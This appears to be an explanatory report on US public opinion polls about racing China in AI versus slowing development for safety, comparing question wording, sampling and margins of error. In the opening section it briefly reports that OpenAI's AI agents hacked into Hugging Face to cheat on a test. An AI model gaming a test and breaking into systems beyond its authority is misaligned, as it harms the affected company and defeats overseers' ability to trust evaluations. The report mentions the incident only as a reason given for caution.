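# American public opinion on racing China in AI or putting safety first

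## What is the dispute, and do Americans want the United States to lead in AI?

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether the United States should hurry to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI), accept slower development for the sake of safety, or seek agreements with other governments. Most surveys find that people want both American leadership and safety rules. When pollsters make people choose between the two, a majority usually picks safety, though the wording affects the results and at least one poll found the opposite.

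The question became more pressing in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and President Donald Trump replied that he did not want to give up the American lead.

### The race argument and the case for caution

The race argument is that the United States must develop AI quickly, with few restrictions, because China will otherwise take the lead. The Trump administration made it in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance that will bring the winner prosperity and national security. The plan's first item on innovation is removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and its section on diplomacy includes countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check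 AI development* (2026). He also said that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security.

The best-known recent case for caution is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's first reason is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.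 The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to the first step and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, also called for action to slow development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

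These positions overlap, but they differ on whether leadership or safety should give way when the two conflict. The Action Plan includes research on controlling and evaluating AI systems. Amodei says the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he does not propose a pause (a temporary halt to building more powerful systems). A person can want both American leadership and safety rules, so a poll question about only one of them can't show which side that person is on.

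### How pollsters ask, and whom they ask

Surveys on this topic often use three kinds of question. Importance questions ask how much a goal matters, without mentioning any downside. Trade-off questions make people choose between two goals, such as faster development and stricter safety rules. Single-proposal questions ask whether people support or oppose one policy, without offering an alternative.

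In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters more than one kind of question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority supported maintaining America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress. A majority of the same sample also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Read alone, the first result seems to support the race argument and the second seems to support caution. Questions about a single proposal have a similar weakness. People can say yes when asked whether companies should test their models before release, even if they would drop the idea as soon as it slowed anything down.

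Polls also differ in how they find people. For a probability sample, a pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, mails invitations to randomly chosen households from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to its *Methodology* (2026). Pew invites the adult with the next birthday in each household. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) uses a similar method. Its list covers about 97% of the household population, and it recruits some people at the door, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

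An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The Harvard Harris Poll (2025) used such panels to reach 2,413 registered voters. It then weighted their answers by age, education, party and other traits, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembled the population. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits that the pollster measures, but it does less for other differences. People who take surveys for fun or money may also be keener on technology, for instance. Online panels are quick, and advocacy groups often use them. One such group, the AI Policy Institute, reached 1,007 likely voters over web panels in two days, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). It weighted their answers partly by whether they had passed attention checks.

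Nearly every poll comes with a margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. For Pew's June 2026 sample of 3,488 adults, the formula gives 1.7 points, but Pew reports 1.8 because it accounts for the precision lost to weighting. For AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, the formula gives 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. The Harvard Harris Poll reports 1.99, almost exactly the formula's figure for its sample size, so it seems not to adjust for weighting. Its smaller margin therefore doesn't show that it is more accurate than AP-NORC's poll. The formula is also harder to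 justify for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows what chance a given American had of being in the pool.

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who gets sampled. It leaves out errors that arise because many people can't be reached or won't answer. Of those Pew approached in its recruitment surveys, 12% responded; 74% of these agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active by June 2026, and 86% of the members Pew then sampled completed the survey. Multiplied together, these rates give about 3%. The margin also leaves out wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a pollster phrases a question or what the pollster asked before it. Pew warns of these effects in its methodology, and for the questions in this field they can be far larger than two points.

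### How many Americans want the United States to lead

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, asked 2,000 Americans two questions in spring 2025. The first was how important it is for the United States to lead in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. Another 13% chose the midpoint, and about 15% chose a lower number. The second question was how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. The results were nearly the same, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or more.

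People who rated themselves more familiar with AI also rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that support for American leadership has more to do with the opportunities of AI, while worry about China reflects wider attitudes toward China. That's plausible, but familiarity and support for American leadership may also go together because people who like AI both use it more and want their country to be good at it.

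Pew asked a similar question in June 2026 and got what looks like a much cooler answer. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. The groups differed widely:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
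|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Some college or less | 39% | 35% | 24% |

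The 20-point gap between the parties is much too large to be sampling error, since the margins of error are 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats. The age gap is even larger, and more adults under 30 call leadership unimportant than very important. In RAND's survey, conducted a year apart from this one and using a different scale, men and older people also gave higher ratings, and people with a high school diploma or less gave lower ones.

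Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but only 43% consider this extremely or very important. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% call it extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. That makes 77% who think leadership is at least somewhat important, including 69% of Democrats. RAND's 72% uses a similarly low threshold, because a 6 on its scale is one step above neutral. Gallup's finding that 79% want the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries is consistent with these results, since a person who cares only a little about leading can still prefer it to falling behind.

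Even if we count only ratings of 8 or more in RAND's survey, the share is still 56%, well above Pew's 43%. The two questions are too different to show whether enthusiasm declined between 2025 and 2026. RAND asked about the use of AI as well as its development, and tied the top of its scale to the national interest. Pew labeled every point on its scale, and "extremely important" may be harder to choose than the top number on a numbered scale.

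Neither survey shows how leadership compares with other things people want. AP-NORC came closer in late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, by asking adults to rate several priorities for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nearly as many said this about protecting workers, and most said it about economic growth and environmental harm. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly less than half said it about competing with China, close to Pew's 43%.

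*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to human control, workers and innovation, but Republicans rated competition with other countries higher than Democrats did. This makes human control a more widely shared priority than competition with China. However, respondents rated each item separately and could call all of them very important. The 30-point difference therefore reflects how many people care strongly about each goal, but does not show which they would choose if one came at the other's expense.

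### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Arguments for racing China are usually about keeping a lead. Trump says the United States is ahead of China, and the Action Plan calls the country the global leader in AI models and computing hardware. Few Americans agree. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, 30% named China and 17% named the United States.

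Seven months earlier, the polling firm Morning Consult had found nearly the reverse. It surveyed 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November 2025 for TechNet, a technology trade association. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 48% said the United States was leading the AI race, 25% said China was, and 25% were unsure.

The polls' different answer options can't fully explain their different results. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2026) offered "about equally advanced" as a choice. Morning Consult offered only a list of countries and "unsure", so people who thought it was a tie had to pick a country or say they didn't know. Even if all of the 18% who told Pew the countries were equal had chosen the United States instead, the American share would have risen only to 30%, still far below Morning Consult's 48%. Offering a tie can only lower China's share, yet that share was 11 points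 higher in Pew's poll.

The polls' different samples explain little of the gap between their results. Morning Consult interviewed registered voters and Pew interviewed all adults, but no more than 18% of any group Pew reported, including men and people who use AI chatbots, said the United States was ahead.

The two surveys also differ in their dates and the rest of their wording. Chinese AI was often in the news between them. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a Stanford report that found China had nearly closed the gap with the United States. As of March, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes on chatbots' answers. The United States still had more top models, 50 to 30, but China had far more industrial robots and a larger share of citations to AI research. People who heard about this could reasonably have moved toward "equal" or "not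 sure", and some may have concluded that China was ahead.

The wording could have mattered too. Morning Consult asked about "development and implementation", while Pew asked only about development. Morning Consult had also just asked people how confident they felt using AI tools, giving ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude as examples. These are all American, and may have been fresh in people's minds when they were asked which country leads. No pollster has asked the same question on both dates, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from people changing their minds.

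Pew found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say China is more advanced in AI (43% against 30%), and women more likely than men (41% against 31%), but Democrats and women attach less importance to American leadership. Group averages can't settle what is true of individuals, but these give little reason to think that Americans want to lead because they fear having fallen behind.

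## What do Americans choose when safety could cost speed or the lead?

Polls since 2023 have found that very few Americans want AI to develop faster, which is a separate question from whether they want the United States to lead in AI.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Of those voters, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AIPI announced its own launch alongside the results and said it would advocate a cautious approach.

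The size of the majority depended on the choices offered. AI Impacts, a research group, lists several polls from around that time. Public First, a policy research and polling firm, let people choose to continue at around the same pace, and 39% did, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. By contrast, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" in an AIPI poll that first had people read brief arguments. TIME later reported this as 82% wanting to slow AI development down, which is a bit different, since someone can favor going slowly and deliberately while believing that companies already do.

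By 2026, pollsters usually asked whether AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. In a late July Economist/YouGov poll of 1,559 adult citizens, 63% said too quickly, 24% said about right and 2% said too slowly (YouGov, 2026). In AP-NORC's late September poll, 64% said too quickly, about a quarter said about right and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow. YouGov used an opt-in panel and AP-NORC used a probability sample, so the majority saying too quickly is probably not due to the kind of people who sign up for online surveys. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also gives 63%, from a February survey. The year's highest figure was 71%, from a May Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

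These numbers are higher than one from 2023, when 49% of respondents to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey called the pace too fast and 30% called it fine, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The pollsters asked the question differently, so the rise could be partly artificial. Better evidence of a change comes from Fox News (2025), which asked voters in both May 2023 and December 2025 how concerned they were about AI. The share who were extremely or very concerned rose from 56% to 63%, a little more than sampling error would normally produce.

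Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too quickly, but Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think so, by 76% to 54% in AP-NORC's poll and 68% to 56% in YouGov's July poll. The gap was smaller two months earlier, when YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought so.

People who think AI is moving too fast could still accept the race argument that the United States must not slow down while China keeps going. To test whether they do, pollsters have to ask about a slower pace that comes with a downside, such as losing the lead to China.

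### When the cost is slower development

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked adults to choose between two options. One was for the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The other was to develop AI as quickly as possible, "even if it means reducing rules" on safety and data security. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Majorities of Democrats (88%), Republicans (79%) and independents (79%) chose the rules.

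The question is fairly balanced because both answers involve giving something up, and the partner organization has no obvious interest in a result that favors slower development. However, Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so people who mainly worry about their personal information also had a reason to choose the rules. It also asked about "maintaining" rules without specifying any, and people may be more willing to keep rules they assume already exist than to add new ones.

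The survey also gives a way to check whether the people who want American leadership are the same people who want safety rules. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Imagine 100 adults who match both results. Of these, 21 don't consider the lead important and 20 don't choose the rules. Even if these are entirely different people, they add up to only 41, which leaves 59 who hold both views:

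minimum overlap = 79 + 80 − 100 = 59

Between 59% and 79% of respondents both want the United States ahead and would keep safety rules even if these slowed development. So at least about three-quarters of those who want the United States ahead (59 of 79) would still keep the rules.

The calculation only works if both percentages describe the same population. Vigers and Lall present both as shares of Americans in general, though they don't state that every respondent answered both questions. If Gallup had given each question to a random half of its sample, 59% would still be a reasonable estimate, since both halves would represent the same adults. The estimate would be too high if Gallup had asked one of the questions only of people who gave a particular answer to an earlier one. For example, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway. If Gallup had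 asked only them about leadership, the 79% would equal about 67% of all adults, and the minimum overlap would fall to 47%. Nothing in the article suggests such a restriction, so 59% is probably about right, give or take the sampling error in both figures.

So most Americans can want the lead and still accept some delay, but they might not accept losing the lead. Someone who thinks the United States is far ahead, or that safety rules would delay it by only a few months, could choose the rules in Gallup's question without expecting China to benefit.

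### When speed would keep the country ahead of China

Some polls mention China as a reason to go faster. In late June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" or "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

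The comparison favored caution, though. AIPI gave the careful option its own national security benefit, so people worried about China had a good reason to choose it. Respondents also didn't have to accept that another country might develop the technology first.

A second question in the same poll was closer to the race argument but had a similar problem. Half of voters said the United States should use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing rules. Only 23% said it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The first option assumes that the United States is ahead and can restrain every other country, including China, which would remove the main worry behind the race argument. Even so, only half chose it, compared with three-quarters for the careful approach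 in the first question, and more than a quarter chose neither.

Fox News used simpler wording in December 2025. It asked 1,001 registered voters, whom it drew at random from a national voter file, what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be. The options were:

- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (19%)
- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" (80%)

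*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that majorities in every group chose careful development, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to do so. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together, rotated the order of the options, and used a better sample than an opt-in panel.

This question also didn't say what would be given up to develop AI carefully. Supporting careful development is also different from supporting regulation. In the previous question, Fox News asked whom people trusted most to regulate AI, and the tech industry came first with 28%, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress. Some voters who want AI companies to be careful evidently trust the companies to regulate themselves.

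Five months later, Fox News asked a different sample about priorities for regulation, without mentioning China. The totals were almost the same. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation and 19% did the reverse. Most Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) put protecting the public first.

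The age pattern reversed between December and May, however. In December, when the alternative to care was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely to choose care than those 65 and over. In May, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. The December result fits with the importance ratings from Pew Research Center (2026), in which older people cared much more about American leadership. Older voters may be more cautious about AI in general but more responsive to the mention of China, though this is only a guess because the rest of the wording changed too.

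In AIPI's June 2026 poll of likely voters, 69% chose a focus on safety review and 19% chose a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly. AIPI first told them that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about national security risks from models released without review. Democrats chose safety review by 74% to 18% and Republicans by 62% to 23%. The wording probably helped the safety side, because the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure, while the other option had no comparable list of benefits.

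The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions about federal oversight in that survey. Support was lowest, at 59%, for government testing of advanced models. That question included the objection that testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over companies.

In the same survey, AIPI asked which goal mattered more in AI policy: keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Voters chose the first by 71% to 17%, including 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. Advocates of the race argument usually treat developers' freedom as the way to keep the advantage, but AIPI asked voters to choose between the two.

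### When caution could cost the lead

In the hardest version of the choice, people are told that caution could let China take the lead. The earliest poll to offer this choice, published by Public First in May 2024, is also the main exception to the pattern. It gave Americans two options. In the first, the United States would stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, "to ensure it has the world's most powerful systems". In the second, it would develop AI responsibly, even if this meant "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead". Respondents preferred the first option by 43% to 35%, and about 22% didn't know, according to Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*. Among those who made a choice, that works out to 55% to 45%.

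Both parties were split. Older, wealthier, better educated and more right-wing people were slightly more likely to choose the frontier, but about a third of people in these groups chose responsible development.

Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (March 2026) reported an online survey of 1,000 registered voters by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation (48% against 42%). An earlier Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts also asked about the bigger risk, but the only danger it gave for regulation was slower development. In that poll, 75% saw unchecked development as the bigger risk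 and 21% saw regulation as the bigger risk. The polls differ in timing and other ways, but the much narrower gap in Rasmussen's poll is what one would expect if the thought of losing to China makes people hesitate to support regulation.

Change Research got a clearer result when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these meant potentially giving up the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than Democrats or independents. In the firm's March 2025 survey, where the stated drawback was that American companies would be less competitive, majorities in every party supported stricter rules. Republicans may mind losing to China more than a loss of competitiveness, or some may have changed their minds during the year.

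The table compares the costs that people had to accept if they chose caution:

| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues for Public First, May 2024 | Slowing down and letting countries like China lead | 35% | 43% |
| AIPI poll in TIME, June 2024 (second question) | None; the United States restrains every country | 50% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
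| Fox News, December 2025 | None | 80% | 19% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Countries like China might lead | 43% | 33% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | China could take the lead | Majority | Minority |
| AIPI, June 2026 | None | 69% | 19% |

The majorities of 69% to 80% for caution all come from questions in which caution had no drawback or only took more time. When people had to accept that China might lead, 35% chose caution in one poll, 43% in another and a majority in a third. The 80% figures therefore seem to overstate how many Americans would give up the lead for safety.

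### Why did Public First get a different answer?

Timing is one possible explanation. In Rasmussen's polling, the share of Americans who think programs like ChatGPT are bad for America rose by 11 points between July 2025 and March 2026, which could help explain why respondents in the 2026 polls favored regulation. But timing can't explain the difference from AIPI's question, on which 75% in each party chose the careful approach only a month after Public First published its result, because opinion doesn't usually move that far so quickly.

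The wording better explains that gap. Public First's cautious option required respondents to accept both a slower pace and another country's lead, and "letting" China take the lead sounds like a deliberate surrender. The frontier option had no downside. Respondents who chose it didn't have to accept weaker safety rules or a greater chance of an accident, as they did in Gallup's question. AIPI's careful approach, by contrast, protected the country from its adversaries and didn't involve letting China take the lead.

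Comparing Public First with Change Research is harder, because both polls included the possible loss of the lead to China. Change Research described the loss as only potential and offered "stricter rules" in return, while Public First offered "responsible" development, which is vaguer. Some people who chose the frontier option may have assumed that American companies would develop AI responsibly anyway. The polls were also nearly two years apart, so it's hard to say how much each difference mattered.

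The people behind both polls had views on the issue. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword to the Public First report and argued that the United States must stay on the frontier of AI development, while AIPI favors caution. This doesn't make either result wrong, but in each poll the option closer to those views was worded in a way that made it easier to choose.

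Public First's other findings suggest that many people were torn. Respondents agreed almost equally with the arguments it listed for each side. When asked to explain their choices, those who chose the frontier gave fairly similar reasons, mostly about the danger of letting countries such as China get ahead, while those who chose responsible development had a wider range of worries, from deepfakes to robots taking over. One Republican man aged 55 to 64 thought that other countries would have no limits and would pass the United States if it accepted any. Another Republican man in that age group also saw China as a threat, but thought the United States could deal with China better than with AI running amok.

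## Do Americans want a pause, an international agreement, or limits on China?

Some people who chose speed in Public First's poll expected other countries to accept no limits. That is a reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that China would also follow. Headlines often merge four policies that differ in which countries they would limit. A pause would stop companies from building more powerful AI systems for a while. Coordination with allies would give friendly countries common rules or joint projects, whatever China did. An agreement with China would limit both rivals. Export controls and similar measures would slow China without slowing the United States. Most poll questions cover only one of these policies, and people can support one and reject another.

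### A pause

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 adults, quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In response, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. YouGov didn't mention anyone who disagreed with the letter, which could have raised support.

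Two polls later that month checked this. YouGov randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, told 2,444 adults that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and also gave them an objection from other leaders. The last row of the table comes from *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a poll of 1,509 adults by the survey firm Verasight.

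| Poll | Whose views the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | The letter's signers | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Nobody's | 57% | 22% |
| Same poll | The letter's signers | 61% | 19% |
| Same poll | The letter's signers and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | "Some experts" in favor | 67% | 16% |

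YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so only a large effect would have shown up. Support also fell from 69% to 61% between YouGov's two polls with the same wording, perhaps because the letter was no longer news.

Rethink Priorities found the lowest support for a pause, probably in part because 20% of its respondents chose a neutral option, which YouGov didn't offer. The objection may also have changed some minds, since supporters outnumbered opponents by only two to one, compared with about three to one in YouGov's second poll. Verasight asked about a different pause, which would last until stronger regulations were in place and cover only systems that can outperform humans at most tasks.

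The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, paid for another poll in autumn 2025, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of 2,000 adults, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents also read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against building them, including possible human extinction. This probably made the stakes feel higher than in an ordinary survey, although the list of benefits was as long as the list of risks.

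One of those benefits was "competing with other countries", which 60% called a good reason to develop expert-level AI, according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. At least 24% of respondents must therefore have called competition a good reason and still supported the pause.

YouGov, Verasight and the Future of Life Institute all left China out of their pause questions. YouGov said the letter called for a "world-wide" pause, so respondents could reasonably have assumed that Chinese labs would stop too. The other two didn't say who would pause. The results of all three polls can't show how many supporters would change their minds if China didn't pause.

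Support for a pause also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has twice asked about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe, which is effectively a pause. In January 2025, people preferred this ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, according to *AIPI Toplines*. By June 2026, the margin had grown to 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, the ban lost by 20% to 58% in the first poll and 21% to 66% in the second, so its support barely changed. The polls aren't perfectly comparable, because AIPI limited the later one to likely voters and dropped a government board that would have certified each model.

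In that June survey, 82% also supported what sounds like a pause, agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But only about a fifth chose the ban over guardrails. Many people probably think guardrails would be enough to keep control, though the 82% may also be high because the statement came with no alternative. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets support for the ban as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

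### Coordination with other countries

Gallup's 2025 survey asked how the United States should advance its AI technology. Vigers and Lall report that 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. More Democrats than Republicans preferred the broad coalition (58% against 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone.

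This result doesn't establish support for a treaty, because Gallup asked about developing AI together. Someone who wants joint research with Britain and Japan to beat China could choose the same answer as someone who wants common safety rules.

In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, a difference within the three-point margin of error. Balara reports that six in ten Democrats favored coordination, six in ten Republicans favored acting alone, and independents were evenly divided. Voters aged 65 and over favored coordination by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 were split. Older people also care most about American leadership in Pew's data, so wanting to lead doesn't seem to go with wanting to act alone, at least across age groups.

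A month later, AIPI found 55% in favor of working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% against. Republicans supported this by 49% to 33%. Among Republicans with an opinion, 60% were in favor, the reverse of the Fox News result.

The wording probably explains much of this. AIPI compared the standards to existing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which makes them sound normal and practical. Fox News offered acting independently as the alternative, which is attractive in itself, especially to people who dislike international bodies. Sampling may have mattered too, since Fox News used a random sample and AIPI used opt-in panels.

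AIPI's question included a version of the race argument. Respondents read that agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions", and the argument for agreements mentioned only allies. So a majority supported coordination after being warned that China might not take part. Fox News didn't say which countries it meant, and some respondents may have assumed they included China.

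Asking people directly about cooperation may also exaggerate how much they care about it. Experiments can reduce this problem by presenting cooperation as one of several features of a policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

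Across the seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 points more often when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation. The gap between international and national rules was only about 3 points. Both gaps understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals matched on any given feature, and those choices reveal nothing about it. If *q* is how often people chose the safety proposal when the aims differed, then:

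0.57 × (2*q* − 1) = 0.12

This makes *q* about 61%. The same calculation gives about 53% for international rules, which is close to a coin toss.

Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety but no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and people in the other five countries (Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom) preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive positions. That's plausible, but it rests on only two countries. The proposals also didn't name the participating countries, so the American result could combine people who would like rules shared with allies and people who would dislike a deal with China.

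### An agreement that includes China

The main poll evidence on an agreement with China is about trust. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal, though 16% of Gen Z adults did.

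We can't tell from distrust alone whether people would support a deal. Some of the 74% presumably think any agreement would be worthless. Others might accept one with inspections or some other way to catch cheating. Such checks matter most when the parties don't trust each other. None of these pollsters asked about an agreement that both countries would have to follow and could verify.

This leaves out an important part of the dispute, since a verified deal is meant to prevent the advantage Trump fears China would gain from a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in AP-NORC's September poll. But his handling of AI covers everything from jobs to regulation, so this result doesn't show what people think about negotiating with China.

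American Compass (2026), a think tank, asked about dealing with China in general. With YouGov, it surveyed 1,000 registered voters in early May, the week before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. By 66% to 12%, they wanted Trump to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies. Even among the "China Hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, 55% wanted such a deal and 24% wanted the hard line.

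Americans are less open to cooperation on AI itself. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey later that month, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. But only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% favored sharing. People who oppose sharing AI research could still accept mutual limits, since limits don't require giving China any technology, but it's hard to say how many would.

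### Holding China back

Support for keeping American AI away from China has barely changed in two years. In June 2024, 63% of voters told the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) that exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed, according to TIME. In January 2025, AIPI found 63% in favor and 15% opposed on a similar question. In June 2026, 64% supported and 16% opposed restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats in all three polls, but most Democrats agreed.

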